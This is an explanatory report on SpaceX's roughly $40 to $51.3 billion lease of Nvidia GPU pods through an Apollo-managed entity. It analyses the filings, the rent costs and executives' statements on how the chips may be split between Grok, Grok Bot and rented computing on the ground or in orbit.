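# What SpaceX plans to do with the Nvidia chips financed by its $40 billion debt deal

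## SpaceX's AI business and the chips it is buying

SpaceX is an American rocket and satellite company, founded in 2002 and led by Elon Musk, that also develops artificial intelligence and rents computers to other AI developers. In October 2026 it arranged about $40 billion of financing for AI chips from Nvidia, and by December this had become a signed lease for up to $51.3 billion of equipment. An entity managed by an affiliate of Apollo Global Management, a large investment firm, buys the equipment and leases it to SpaceX. SpaceX plans to use the chips in its data centers on the ground. No disclosure found up to early December 2026 shows how it will divide them between its own AI and paying customers.

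The leased equipment will go to data centers that SpaceX selects, according to secwatch.observer's *SpaceX commits to ~$40B GPU finance lease with Apollo-managed entity* (2026), an automated summary of SpaceX's first filing on the deal. SpaceX also plans to put AI chips in orbit, but the leased chips seem unlikely to be part of that plan. The company expects the first leased equipment in the first half of 2027, and its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026), a draft of the prospectus for its stock market listing, gave 2028 as the earliest year for its first AI satellites. SpaceX named no data center sites and gave no chip counts in its second filing, according to Faisal's *SpaceX Signs $51.3 Billion GPU Lease With Apollo* (2026).

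SpaceX also did not name the chip maker in that filing, according to *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs*, from the financial newsletter Second Order by TKN (2026). Press reports identify it as Nvidia, and Musk in August called Nvidia SpaceX's sole supplier of such chips, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Wins Exclusive SpaceX Pact For Space-Based AI Servers*. Musk also praised Vera Rubin, the Nvidia chip generation that follows Blackwell, and Faisal expects the leased equipment to contain Vera Rubin chips. The supplier is therefore almost certainly Nvidia, and the chips are likely to be Vera Rubin.

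### How a rocket company came to buy AI chips

SpaceX got its AI business by buying xAI, another of Musk's companies. Musk founded xAI in 2023 to compete with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and that November xAI released the first version of Grok, the name of both its chatbot and the models behind it. xAI was already running AI chips on a large scale before SpaceX bought it. It had built a supercomputer called Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, and started a data center business, partly to meet its own computing needs (Deseret News, 2026).

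Effective 28 March 2025, xAI bought X, the social network that Musk had acquired as Twitter in 2022. SpaceX then bought xAI, including X, effective 2 February 2026. In its prospectus, SpaceX describes X as both a distribution channel and a source of data for Grok, with about 350 million posts a day.

SpaceX justified this merger to investors mostly with a plan to put data centers in space. It argued that data centers on Earth compete for scarce electricity, while satellites in the right orbit get almost constant sunlight, and that it already builds satellites in large numbers and has the rockets to launch them. That plan is for later hardware. In February, SpaceX acquired data centers on the ground and a construction program.

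The AI program was already larger than the rocket business in capital expenditure, the money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings, power plants and chips. Because Musk controlled both companies, SpaceX restated its accounts from before the merger to include xAI and X, so the prospectus has AI figures for 2025. That year, capital expenditure was $12.7 billion for AI, or 61% of the total, against $3.8 billion for rockets and $4.2 billion for Starlink, the satellite internet service. AI's share rose to 76% in the first quarter of 2026 and, on HotHardware's figures, to about 86% in the second. It works out at about 84% for the third quarter, just before the October financing, based on the AI spending in EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) and the company total in Gerut's *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*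 (2026).

SpaceX would like to make some of its own chips. It has announced Terafab, a chip manufacturing initiative with Intel and the carmaker Tesla, which Musk also leads. But when SpaceX filed its draft prospectus in June, the partners had not yet agreed on any specific project. SpaceX therefore realistically had to buy or lease the equipment arriving in early 2027 from an outside supplier.

SpaceX's shares have traded publicly since 12 June 2026, according to Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company*. As a listed American company, SpaceX must publish quarterly reports on Form 10-Q and disclose major events between reports on Form 8-K. Most of what outsiders know about the chip deal comes from two 8-K filings, which SpaceX would not have had to publish if it were still private.

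On 16 June, four days after the listing, SpaceX announced that it would buy Cursor, a startup whose AI tools help programmers write code, for $60 billion. In July, before the purchase closed, the two companies jointly introduced Grok 4.5, a model for coding and multi-step office work, as Peers reported in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*. The purchase probably closed before the end of September, since SpaceX cited it as one reason for its third-quarter revenue growth.

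### What the Super Intelligence segment contains

SpaceX divides its accounts into three segments: Space (mainly rockets), Connectivity (mainly Starlink) and Super Intelligence, which was called Artificial Intelligence until SpaceX renamed it in the third-quarter report. In the prospectus, that segment consisted of AI computing, Grok and X, and SpaceX has since added Cursor. These businesses use AI chips, or GPUs, in different ways.

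SpaceX rents its chips to other companies, which decide what the chips do, and it books this compute rental as cloud services. Gerut names two such customers that compete with Grok: Google and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

SpaceX needs chips to train each new version of Grok and to run the finished versions when people ask questions, generate images or call the model from other programs. By SpaceX's count, about 117 million people a month were using Grok's AI features at the end of March 2026. Cursor mostly needs chips to run the models that generate its code suggestions, but it is also involved in building models, as the joint work on Grok 4.5 shows.

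X earns its money from advertising. In the prospectus, its main link to AI computing is Grok, which uses posts from X to stay current and answers users' questions inside the network. X alone is unlikely to account for much of a GPU order this large.

SpaceX's accounts are too coarse to show how it uses its chips. According to EconoTimes, the company splits Super Intelligence revenue into two lines, advertising and "solutions and infrastructure". These add up to the whole segment, so the second line must include sales of Grok and Cursor as well as compute rental. Even a finer breakdown of revenue would be a poor guide to chip use, because GPUs training the next Grok, unlike rented ones, bring in no revenue during that time.

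### GPUs, racks and the work they do

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip originally developed to draw images on screens. It performs thousands of simple calculations at the same time. AI models work mostly by multiplying large tables of numbers, which can be split into many small calculations, so most developers build and run their models on GPUs.

A leading model is far too large for one GPU, so Nvidia designs racks, which are cabinets of many GPUs and some ordinary processors, networked to work as one machine. A group of connected racks is called a pod. SpaceX uses the term "GPU pod" in its filings for the equipment it is leasing.

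Training builds a model from data. The model makes predictions about text, images or other material. Software measures how far off they are and adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that the next predictions are slightly better. After enough repetitions, the parameters hold what the model has learned. SpaceX said in the prospectus that it expected its coming models to have several trillion parameters. Training models that large requires many GPUs at once, and they must constantly exchange results, so developers put a lot of effort into the links between racks.

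Inference is running the finished model for users. The model's parameters no longer change, and the GPUs use them to calculate an answer to each request. A request takes far less computation than a training run, but millions of users send them all day. Since the first "reasoning" models of 2024, developers have also learned that a model gives better answers if it computes for longer before replying, so the work per request has grown.

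Operators measure data centers by electrical power because electricity supply usually limits how many chips a site can run. A megawatt is a million watts, roughly the average draw of 800 American homes. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. SpaceX also uses power to report its "nameplate compute", which Second Order by TKN explains as the number of installed GPUs multiplied by the power each one takes, including overheads.

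Switching a rack from training to inference, or from SpaceX's own work to a customer's, is mostly a matter of changing software. A trained model is in effect a very large file of numbers. An operator stops the programs on the rack, clears the memory and loads something else. The new user can connect over a network from a thousand miles away. A rack that helped train Grok in March can run another company's chatbot in April without rewiring.

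SpaceX has already made a change of this kind. xAI built Colossus for Grok, but in May 2026 SpaceX agreed to let Anthropic use a large number of GPUs there, and within weeks it made a similar agreement with Google. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes the business as renting out unused capacity. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that Anthropic, a direct competitor, is renting the servers that train Grok. In Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026), one analyst, Cory Johnson of Epistrophy Capital Research, said the capacity was free because Grok had failed to impress in a competitive market.

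Sites and contracts limit this flexibility. Training a large model requires many racks with fast connections in one place, whereas inference can run on a few racks almost anywhere, so a small or poorly connected site suits inference better. Anthropic's agreement runs through May 2029, so SpaceX cannot simply take that capacity back for Grok. New equipment that SpaceX has not yet promised to anyone carries no such restriction, but outsiders do not know whether it has promised any of the leased pods.

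SpaceX treats its allocation of chips as adjustable over time. In its prospectus, the company counts the ability to move computing between training and inference among the qualities that will decide who wins in AI. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the third quarter lists obtaining enough power and GPUs among the conditions for expanding the company's "SI products, services, and compute infrastructure" (SI stands for Super Intelligence). That phrase covers Grok, Cursor and the rental business. The GPUs could serve any mix of these, so the purchase alone doesn't show how SpaceX will use them.

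### Dates of the deal

- Early October 2026: The press reports that SpaceX is seeking $40 billion to buy Nvidia hardware. Leong (2026), in *SpaceX Eyes $40 Billion NVIDIA Shopping Spree To Power Its AI Push*, covers the plan on 7 October. On the same day Holloway (2026), in *SpaceX Nvidia Chip Deal*, points out that none of the four parties has confirmed it.
- 25 October: Musk posts that SpaceX has settled the $40 billion financing. A related headline on 每经网's *SpaceX拟与阿波罗达成约400亿美元GPU设备融资租赁协议* (2026), a page of Chinese business news, carries the statement under the next day's date.
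- 26 October: SpaceX files its first 8-K on the deal, two days after signing a binding commitment letter. The Reuters account appears in The Express Tribune's *SpaceX enters $40 billion deal with Apollo for AI chip financing* (2026). SpaceX calls the deal the largest committed GPU financing ever, according to Miller (2026), in *SpaceX Strikes $40B GPU Leasing Deal with Private Credit Players*.
- 20 November: Pricing of the notes, the debt securities that finance the equipment. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Secures Up to $51.3 Billion GPU Financing Deal* (2026) links Apollo and the bank Goldman Sachs to this step.
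- 1 December: SpaceX and the Apollo-managed entity sign the master lease.
- 4 December: SpaceX discloses the signed lease in a second 8-K, which it files after the close of US trading.

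## What the lease and the notes say about the use of the chips

SpaceX has described the deal in its two 8-K filings, and Apollo and Goldman Sachs described it in an announcement on 20 November. All three documents are mostly about the financing. According to the few phrases about use, the equipment will be in data centers on the ground from the first half of 2027. The published terms don't commit the chips to Grok, Cursor or any customer.

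### How the money moves

The money comes mainly from investors who buy notes. Apollo and Goldman Sachs priced about $44 billion of senior and subordinated notes on 20 November, according to Reuters' *Apollo, Goldman lead $44 billion SpaceX GPU debt financing* (2026). Holders of senior notes are repaid before holders of subordinated notes, who take the first losses and normally earn more interest in return. BlackRock, Goldman Sachs's asset management arm and accounts that the investment firm KKR advises made anchor commitments, which are promises to buy that help to attract other investors.

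The lessor, the entity managed by an Apollo affiliate, uses this money to buy GPU pods and related equipment, which it leases to SpaceX. A master lease contains the common terms, and each batch of equipment has its own schedule. In October SpaceX expected each schedule to run for five to five and a quarter years, and in December it expected about five. SpaceX pays the lessor 15% of a batch's cost before the lessor buys it, according to Second Order by TKN, and pays rent every quarter once the schedule starts.

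Once SpaceX has paid everything due on a batch, it can buy the equipment for a nominal sum. To end the lease early, it must pay the whole remaining balance plus a "make-whole" amount, which compensates for lost interest. The arrangement is economically close to buying the chips on credit. SpaceX has no cheap way to return them if demand for Grok or for rented computing disappoints, so it presumably expects to use them for at least five years.

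The rent and the payments due to investors are the same whether a pod trains Grok, serves Anthropic or stands idle. Some lenders instead finance GPUs against a particular customer's contract, and those loan terms can reveal who will use the chips. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) considered this possibility in October, when the deal had only been reported in the press. It listed three things that could support an investment-grade rating on the debt: SpaceX's own standing, the contracts that the chips would serve, or the credit of Nvidia, which is both the supplier and a SpaceX shareholder.

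The terms published since then suggest that investors are relying on SpaceX's own standing and the value of the equipment. Jamshid Ehsani, a partner at Apollo, stressed downside protection and an asset-based structure, according to *阿波罗与高盛完成440亿美元SpaceX GPU融资定价* (2026), a report on the announcement by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Neither that report nor the Reuters one mentions a customer contract behind the notes. Investors may have seen private forecasts of who would use the chips, but SpaceX did not have to name a customer publicly to raise the money.

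### From $40 billion to $51.3 billion

The press has attached several sizes to this deal, partly because it grew and partly because the figures measure different things.

| Date (2026) | Amount | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 October | about $40 billion | Borrowing under discussion: roughly $10 billion of bank loans and $30 billion of investment-grade debt |
| 26 October | about $40 billion | Principal that SpaceX expected to repay over all the lease schedules |
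| 18 November | $40.2 billion | Proposed sale of asset-backed securities |
| 20 November | about $44 billion | Notes that Apollo and Goldman Sachs priced |
| 4 December | about $43.6 billion | The part of the equipment's cost that the lessor finances and SpaceX repays |
| 4 December | up to $51.3 billion | The full cost of the equipment |

The first row comes from a *Financial Times* report that Cape Fear Advisors summarized. The talks were then at an early stage, and the parties expected to close in 2027. According to EconoTimes' *Goldman Sachs and Apollo to Lead SpaceX’s Proposed $40.2 Billion Financing* (2026), the plan by mid-November was to sell asset-backed securities, which are debts that a borrower repays from the income of particular assets, here the leased pods. Apollo and Goldman Sachs then increased the size of the sale because of strong demand, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo,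 Goldman Sachs Price Approximately $44 Billion in SpaceX GPU Notes* (2026).

The October terms included no initial payment, so the $40 billion of borrowing presumably covered the whole price of the equipment. Under the December terms, the lessor finances $43.6 billion and SpaceX pays about $7.7 billion up front, for a total of about $51.3 billion. SpaceX's cash therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the $11.3 billion increase, while the borrowing grew by only about 9%. Rounding probably explains the difference between the $43.6 billion and the $44 billion of notes.

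Faisal describes the price as a quarter larger than first announced. That is roughly right for the equipment (the rise is 28%), but much too high for the debt. The $51.3 billion is a maximum. If the lessor buys less, the initial payments and the rent fall proportionally.

SpaceX could be getting more pods for the extra money, paying more for each one, or both. Apollo and Goldman Sachs gave investor demand as the only reason for enlarging the note sale, so the increase is poor evidence that SpaceX has changed its plans for the chips.

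### The wording on place, equipment and time

According to Faisal, the December filing keeps October's wording about data centers that SpaceX selects. SpaceX, not the lessor or the noteholders, therefore chooses where the chips go. It also doesn't have to own the buildings. EconoTimes refers to SpaceX's data centers, and the sites the company already runs are the obvious candidates, but rented space would also fit the filings' wording.

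Apollo and Goldman Sachs expect the notes to pay for chips for what they call SpaceX's "terrestrial compute buildout", according to Reuters's report on the November announcement. IT之家 likewise writes of computing infrastructure on the ground. SpaceX had promoted its merger with xAI with a plan for data centers in orbit, so an investor in these notes might reasonably have wondered whether the equipment would stay on Earth. Its location matters because a lessor can repossess a rack in Tennessee if the rent stops but could hardly repossess a satellite.

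This description is good evidence against an orbital use, because Apollo and Goldman Sachs were using it to raise money and are unlikely to have published it without SpaceX's agreement. It does not narrow the use any further, since a "compute buildout" could serve SpaceX's own models as easily as paying customers.

SpaceX committed only to "GPU pods and related equipment", but the announcement names Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. The identification of the chips is therefore considerably firmer than in October, when it rested on press reports and Musk's remarks. The name doesn't help much in determining what SpaceX will use the chips for, because Nvidia sells Vera Rubin for training as well as inference.

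The sources all put the first deliveries in the first half of 2027, but they seem to differ on whether everything will arrive by then. According to Reuters, the lease schedules should start when the equipment arrives in the first half of the year, which sounds as if all of it will come by June. 每经网, summarizing the October filing, says deliveries will come in batches starting in the first half, and Faisal also gives that period for the first deliveries only. If they are right, some batches could arrive in the second half of 2027 or later. That seems more realistic, given how many pods have to be installed.

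Each schedule and its rent start on delivery, so SpaceX would owe rent even on pods in a hall without electricity. That gives it a strong reason to send the first batches to places that will have power by mid-2027, though Second Order by TKN describes powered halls as the step most likely to cause trouble.

The chips could also arrive late. The *Taipei Times* reported on 6 December that Nvidia was re-examining some shipments of controlled products in Taiwan for compliance with American rules, according to Second Order by TKN. The newsletter does not report that SpaceX's order is among them. If deliveries are late, SpaceX pays the 15% and the rent later but owes the same amount.

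### What SpaceX has left out

Sites and chip counts are missing, and the accounts of SpaceX's filings also mention no customers. They give no breakdown of use between training and inference, or between SpaceX's own work and rental.

We can't infer much from this silence. SpaceX made the October filing under Item 8.01 of Form 8-K, which covers other events that a company considers important to investors. It made the December filing under Item 2.03, which covers new financial obligations. That item requires a company to give the date, amount and main terms of what it owes, but does not require it to explain what it will do with the equipment. SpaceX also has commercial reasons to keep quiet, since competitors and landowners could use a list of sites.

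It is less clear whether SpaceX may move the pods or sublet them. Neither the secwatch.observer summary of the October filing nor the Second Order by TKN account of the December one mentions a clause about this. Equipment leases commonly require the lessor's consent before the user moves or sublets the equipment, because the lessor wants to know where its property is and who has it. This lease may well include such a clause.

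Even so, a ban on subletting would probably not stop SpaceX from selling computing time. Subletting normally means handing over the equipment, but when SpaceX rents out computing time, it keeps and operates the machines. The lessor's lawyers could have written a broader restriction, but it would be odd for them to forbid a business that helps SpaceX pay the rent.

A restriction on moving the pods would matter more, because it would make SpaceX's initial choice of site hard to reverse. SpaceX could still switch a pod from Grok to a customer by changing the software.

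### What the chips will cost each year

For a batch of equipment that costs $1 billion, SpaceX first pays 15%, or $150 million, as initial rent. The lessor finances the remaining $850 million. Each quarter SpaceX repays one-nineteenth of that, about $44.7 million, plus interest on the balance. The weighted-average interest rate is about 8.28% a year, or 2.07% a quarter, so the first quarter's interest is $17.6 million and the first full payment is $62.3 million. Later payments get smaller as the balance falls.

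The interest depends on when SpaceX makes its payments. In October it planned to pay in twenty equal installments, one at the start of each quarter. The December terms replace these with an initial payment and nineteen equal installments, still twenty payments in all. The initial payment therefore probably replaces the first quarter's installment, and one of the other nineteen is due at the start of each later quarter. I assume this schedule in the figures below, and for the last column I also assume that every batch starts on the same day.

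| | $1 billion batch | Whole lease ($51.3 billion) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paid before purchase | $150 million | $7.7 billion |
| Financed by the lessor | $850 million | $43.6 billion |
| First quarterly payment | $62 million | $3.2 billion |
| Rent in year 1 | $244 million | $12.5 billion |
| Rent in year 3 | $214 million | $11.0 billion |
| Rent in year 5 (three payments) | $140 million | $7.2 billion |
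| Interest over the whole term | $176 million | $9.0 billion |
| Everything SpaceX pays | $1.18 billion | $60.3 billion |

If the first of the nineteen equal payments is due on delivery instead, total interest on the lease drops to about $8.1 billion, a small change relative to $60 billion. The batches will start at different times, so the most expensive twelve months should cost somewhat less than $12.5 billion.

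Including the initial payments, the equipment costs SpaceX an average of about $12 billion a year over five years. SpaceX pays separately for electricity, buildings and staff. The Super Intelligence segment had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and a quarterly payment of $3.2 billion would be about 42% of that. The segment earned that revenue with chips it already had, which have their own costs.

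The $12 billion rent bill gives SpaceX a good reason to use at least part of the new equipment to serve paying users soon. If the pods only trained Grok, SpaceX would have to cover the rent with its existing AI revenue, money from Starlink or money from investors. It could do so for a while, but it can't easily postpone the rent, because the master lease includes the customary events of default and a missed payment would quickly become serious.

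### The earlier chip leases

Musk's companies have leased AI chips in this way before, when they had far less revenue. In January 2026, less than a month before SpaceX bought xAI, Apollo (2026) announced that its funds had led $3.5 billion of financing for Valor Compute Infrastructure, a fund run by the investment firm Valor Equity Partners. Valor's fund was buying $5.4 billion of equipment, including Nvidia's GB200 GPUs, and leasing it to a subsidiary of xAI. Under the "triple net" lease, the subsidiary pays for taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent.

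Apollo may have made a second loan within weeks. SSGA's *VCI Asset Holdings 2*, an investment summary from the asset manager State Street, describes $3.5 billion from Apollo in February 2026 towards a $5.4 billion purchase of GPUs to be leased to SpaceX for five years. This could be the January deal, since the amounts are so close. However, the financial news site Parameter puts the new loan at $3.4 billion and calls it Apollo's second major financing for xAI, part of a $20 billion fundraising effort that Valor was arranging for chips and infrastructure. If the two deals are separate, they cover about $10.8 billion of equipment, roughly a fifth of the new lease's ceiling.

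SpaceX's debt had already risen from $14 billion to about $23 billion during 2025, and much of it was tied to a Valor chip lease, according to Pau and Weinberg in *SpaceX Debt Jumped to $23 Billion Last Year*. The $43.6 billion that SpaceX will repay under the new lease is almost twice that debt.

The earlier leases also weaken the argument that a large rent forces SpaceX to find paying users. According to Parameter, xAI took in $210 million of revenue and spent $7.8 billion on data center infrastructure in the first nine months of 2025. It still leased chips, and its investors covered the shortfall. SpaceX now has much more AI revenue, but the new lease is several times larger, and public shareholders see the company's results every quarter.

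The clearest difference is in how Apollo described the chips' purpose. In January it said they would support xAI's second data center, the Memphis site known as Colossus 2, and the training and development of Grok. In November, according to Reuters and IT之家, it mentioned only the terrestrial buildout. SpaceX may not have chosen the sites yet, or Apollo may simply have written a less detailed text. SpaceX had also become a large seller of computing by then, so the plan may no longer have been for Grok alone. The vaguer wording is weak evidence that SpaceX wants the new chips for more than Grok.

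Even an explicit purpose would not have settled how the chips would be used for five years. SpaceX made its agreement with Anthropic for GPUs at Colossus only four months after Apollo's January announcement, though it is not public whether those GPUs included the Valor chips.

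## What Musk and SpaceX's executives have said

SpaceX's executives have talked more openly about the use of AI chips on earnings calls than the company has in its filings. They have held two calls since the stock market listing, on 4 August and 20 October 2026, both before SpaceX disclosed the chip financing. Their remarks therefore concern all the computing power SpaceX expects to have in 2027, of which the leased pods will be only a part.

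### Who is to get the computing power

Musk gave his most direct answer in August, when UBS analyst John Hodulik asked how much of the capacity arriving in 2027 SpaceX would have to keep for training Grok and how much it could lease to others. According to SpaceX's (2026) transcript, Musk expected maybe 10% to go to Grok training and the rest to go to inference or to customers, who could also use it for training. The 10% is a rough guess rather than a plan, since he offered it for analysts to use in their financial models and added "something like that".

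Musk did not say how much of the other 90% was for Grok's users and how much was for companies that rent computing. On the same call, Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, said SpaceX was expanding to meet Grok's needs and those of other companies, such as Google and Anthropic.

On a call in October, Musk talked mostly about SpaceX's own products. He wants to finish what he called the world's most powerful training cluster, with 440,000 Vera Rubin units, by the end of the second quarter of 2027 to improve Grok, according to a Chinese translation of the call, 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026). Musk also said that most of SpaceX's AI computing might eventually go to Grok Bot, a product that companies can use like a virtual employee. SpaceX had started to deploy it with a few trusted business customers and planned a broad release within weeks.

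Of these plans, the training cluster is the best match for the leased chips. It needs chips of the same Nvidia generation, and its deadline falls at the end of the period when the first leased equipment should arrive. But SpaceX has not said that the lease will finance the cluster. Vera Rubin will make up most of what SpaceX installs in 2027, so the company could equally fill the cluster with chips bought with its own cash.

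The cluster's size is roughly consistent with the 10% figure. Musk expects SpaceX to have at least 13 gigawatts of computing at the end of 2027. A tenth of that is 1.3 gigawatts, or about 3 kilowatts for each of the 440,000 units, a plausible power draw for a Vera Rubin GPU and its share of the rack. The cluster would make up a larger share in mid-2027, when SpaceX has fewer chips in total.

It is less clear what Musk's remark about Grok Bot means for compute rental. He said only that Grok Bot might use most of the computing power, which would leave less than half for training and outside customers combined. In August, however, finance chief Bret Johnsen expected cloud services to be the largest contributor to SpaceX's revenue growth through December. SpaceX may have changed its priorities between the two calls. Musk also had reason to promote Grok Bot, which was a few weeks from its release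 to businesses.

Musk said in August that the output of memory chips, then the main bottleneck, was growing by about 20% a year while demand was growing by 200% or more, and he concluded that computing prices would rise. Johnsen said that new computing equipment was paying for itself in less than a year. SpaceX had signed another $6.7 billion of cloud contracts, covering six months, in the first few weeks of the third quarter.

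Bavto (2026) points out that Johnsen never defined the cost in this calculation. It could include the power plant, cooling, land and financing, or only the GPUs. But even if the true payback period is two years, SpaceX gives up a lot of income for each pod it reserves for training, which makes the low training share more believable. That lost income isn't a reason to favor outside customers over Grok Bot, as long as businesses pay enough for Grok Bot.

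### The plans for 2027 and the spending

By October, Musk considered power, cooling and other infrastructure a bigger constraint than chips. He said he was often spending four days a week in Memphis to get Colossus II running. SpaceX expected to add about 200,000 GB300 chips, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, in each remaining month of 2026. It expected to keep up that pace in 2027, mainly with Vera Rubin chips.

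Cape Fear Advisors quotes Musk as "highly confident" that SpaceX will add 10 gigawatts of computing in 2027, on top of the 2.5 to 3 gigawatts he expected at the end of 2026. SpaceX also plans to add 20 gigawatts of power and cooling in 2027, so that a delayed power project does not leave chips idle.

To add 10 gigawatts in a year, SpaceX would have to install chips considerably faster than the 200,000 a month it planned for late 2026. Cape Fear Advisors assumes each GB300 chip uses 1.4 to 2 kilowatts, so 200,000 chips a month would add 0.28 to 0.4 gigawatts, or 3.4 to 4.8 gigawatts over a year. Vera Rubin chips use more power, but even at 3 kilowatts each, the yearly total would be only 7.2 gigawatts.

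Some outside analysts still take the target seriously. In *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026) argued in August that SpaceX's plans for 2027 were real. In November the Russian technology site ServerNews reported in *SpaceX намерена запустить в 2027 году 10 ГВт мощностей ИИ ЦОД* (2026) that analysts thought 10 gigawatts was achievable if everything went well. That is a lot to assume for a construction program of this size.

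SpaceX's capital expenditure was $19.6 billion in the third quarter, including slightly more than $16.4 billion for AI. Johnsen forecast that the total would rise to between $35 billion and $40 billion in the fourth quarter. If AI keeps its third-quarter share of 84%, it will get between $29 billion and $34 billion of that.

Johnsen's range is separate from the October chip financing, although the top of the range is the same amount. The leased chips do not arrive until 2027. The fourth-quarter money probably goes mostly to the GB300 chips SpaceX is installing now and the buildings and power equipment they need.

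The leased chips may hardly show up in capital expenditure in 2027 either. In the first half of 2026, SpaceX obtained $3.9 billion of equipment through other financing, including the Valor leases, and Cape Fear Advisors notes that the capital expenditure figure excluded it. If SpaceX accounts for the new lease the same way, the figure journalists usually quote will exclude up to $43.6 billion of chips.

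### Musk's exchange with Chamath Palihapitiya

On 25 October the investor Chamath Palihapitiya warned that financing pressure and construction delays could leave AI computing capacity idle in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX closes $40 billion debt financing for GPUs*. Musk replied on X, "Pretty much." He wrote that in the previous few weeks debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centers. He said SpaceX had still raised $40 billion of debt for GPUs because it had an investment-grade rating and income from Starlink and rocket launches. *Elon Musk says SpaceX has raised $40bn in debt* (Stanciuc, 2026) reproduces his explanation in full.

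Musk also predicted that most of the 200 or more "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI computing, would fail or merge, and said SpaceX would not buy any of them. In another post, he described the $40 billion as "primarily callable debt for GPU purchases that will arrive in Q1 and Q2", according to Reuters' *Musk says SpaceX raised $40 billion in debt for GPUs* (2026). He added that the debt was not a major factor in the current quarter.

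Musk agreed that chips could sit idle just after arranging $40 billion for more of them, but his explanation was about his competitors. If a neocloud cannot finance its buildings, its chips sit idle and its customers need another supplier. SpaceX could then charge more for any capacity it has running. This would be a good reason to rent out some of the new chips, but Musk did not give it as one. He also has an interest in casting doubt on companies that compete with SpaceX for these customers.

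Construction delays could also leave SpaceX's own chips idle. In August, Musk was aiming for 20 gigawatts of power and cooling by the end of 2027 but expected to get about 15 because he assumed a quarter of the projects would run late.

The posts described the financing fairly accurately, with some loose wording. "Closed" was premature, since SpaceX did not sign the lease until 1 December. SpaceX can repay early, as "callable" implies, but only if it also pays the make-whole amount. Musk's delivery dates match the filings, at least for the first batches.

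He did not say what the chips were for, and he does not appear to have said anything more specific between then and early December.

### Whether the chips could go into orbit

Some press coverage has connected SpaceX's Nvidia chips with data centers in space. HotHardware's headline on Musk's August decision to build only on Nvidia, for example, mentioned "Space-Based AI Servers". The confusion is understandable because SpaceX plans to use the same generation of chips in orbit and on the ground.

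SpaceX calls its planned AI satellite Starmind. In August, Musk described it as essentially an optimized version of the Vera Rubin NVL72, an Nvidia rack with 72 GPUs. He thinks SpaceX's version will be simpler and cheaper than Nvidia's. He also wants to install it in data centers on the ground, so an order for Starmind computers would not show that the chips were going to space.

SpaceX has moved its timetable up from the 2028 date in the draft prospectus. In June, its executives told investors about a preliminary demonstration planned by the end of 2027, according to two unnamed attendees cited in *SpaceX plans to launch a demonstration of space AI infrastructure in 2027* (2026). Musk said in August that SpaceX expected to start launching Starmind satellites in 2027, and Shotwell repeated this in October.

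The main problem with the idea that the leased chips are meant for orbit is how many there are. The lease must cover well over 100,000 GPUs, because at 100,000 each would cost more than $500,000. If each satellite carries one 72-GPU computer, even 100,000 GPUs would need almost 1,400 satellites. SpaceX had about 10,200 Starlink satellites operating at the end of June, after seven years of launches, and it has yet to launch its first Starmind.

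SpaceX also presumably needs Starship, its largest rocket, to launch AI satellites in large numbers. Starship reached orbit and released working satellites for the first time in late September 2026. Musk expects it to fly once a week sometime in the first half of 2027, but SpaceX also wants those flights for its new Starlink satellites.

Waiting for a launch would also be expensive because the rent starts on delivery. SpaceX would have little reason to take delivery in March for a satellite that might fly in December. This cost, together with the lenders' description of a "terrestrial" buildout, makes it very likely that nearly all the leased chips will stay on the ground. SpaceX might want a few chips for test satellites, but it could buy those outright and not have to ask the lessor.

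Musk's long-term plans for orbit are far larger. Bose reports in *Elon Musk Has An Out-Of-The-World Solution For Solving AI Power Crisis* that Musk has estimated Starship should be able to deliver about 300 gigawatts of solar-powered AI satellites a year. The same article gives a forecast of 123 gigawatts for the power demand of all AI data centers in the United States. The chips arriving in early 2027 would be long out of date before SpaceX could approach the scale Musk describes.

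The lease could still help the orbital program indirectly, because SpaceX could spend some of the cash it keeps on Starship or Starmind. SpaceX pays $7.7 billion before delivery instead of the full $51.3 billion. Even after a year's rent of at most $12.5 billion, it would have about $31 billion more than if it had bought the chips outright.

It is doubtful that much of the cash freed by the lease will go to satellites. The lease may free less than this calculation suggests, because SpaceX might have bought fewer chips without it. The ground program could also easily use up the money, since Cape Fear Advisors estimates that reaching 13 gigawatts would cost at least $225 billion in 2027. And SpaceX had $100 billion in cash and securities at the end of June, so it did not need a chip lease to pay for a few demonstration satellites.

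### How earlier forecasts have turned out

Musk is known for optimistic dates. The two calls were eleven weeks apart, which is long enough to check some of the August forecasts.

| Forecast on 4 August 2026 | Position on 20 October 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Over 2 gigawatts of computing by the end of 2026 (Musk and Johnsen) | 1.7 gigawatts on 30 September; Musk expects 2.5 to 3 by the end of the year |
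| Capital expenditure in the third and fourth quarters similar to the second quarter's $18.4 billion (Johnsen) | $19.6 billion in the third quarter; Johnsen forecasts $35 billion to $40 billion for the fourth |
| Starship's 14th flight at the end of August (Musk) | Starship flew in the last week of September |
| Probably at least one Starship flight a day by about August 2027 (Musk) | Musk expects two a week in the second half of 2027, possibly more by December |

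Musk's short-term forecasts for computing look better than his forecasts for rockets. SpaceX had 1 gigawatt of computing at the end of March and 1.4 at the end of June, mostly at the Colossus sites. After September, it needed 0.3 more to reach the August target. Johnsen expected nearly 2.2 gigawatts by the end of October, according to Cape Fear Advisors, although he said nearly 2 in one transcript. SpaceX will probably beat the August forecast.

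These numbers measure nameplate compute, so an installed GPU counts whether or not it is in use. SpaceX could therefore meet its capacity targets while some of its chips sat idle, the situation Palihapitiya warned about.

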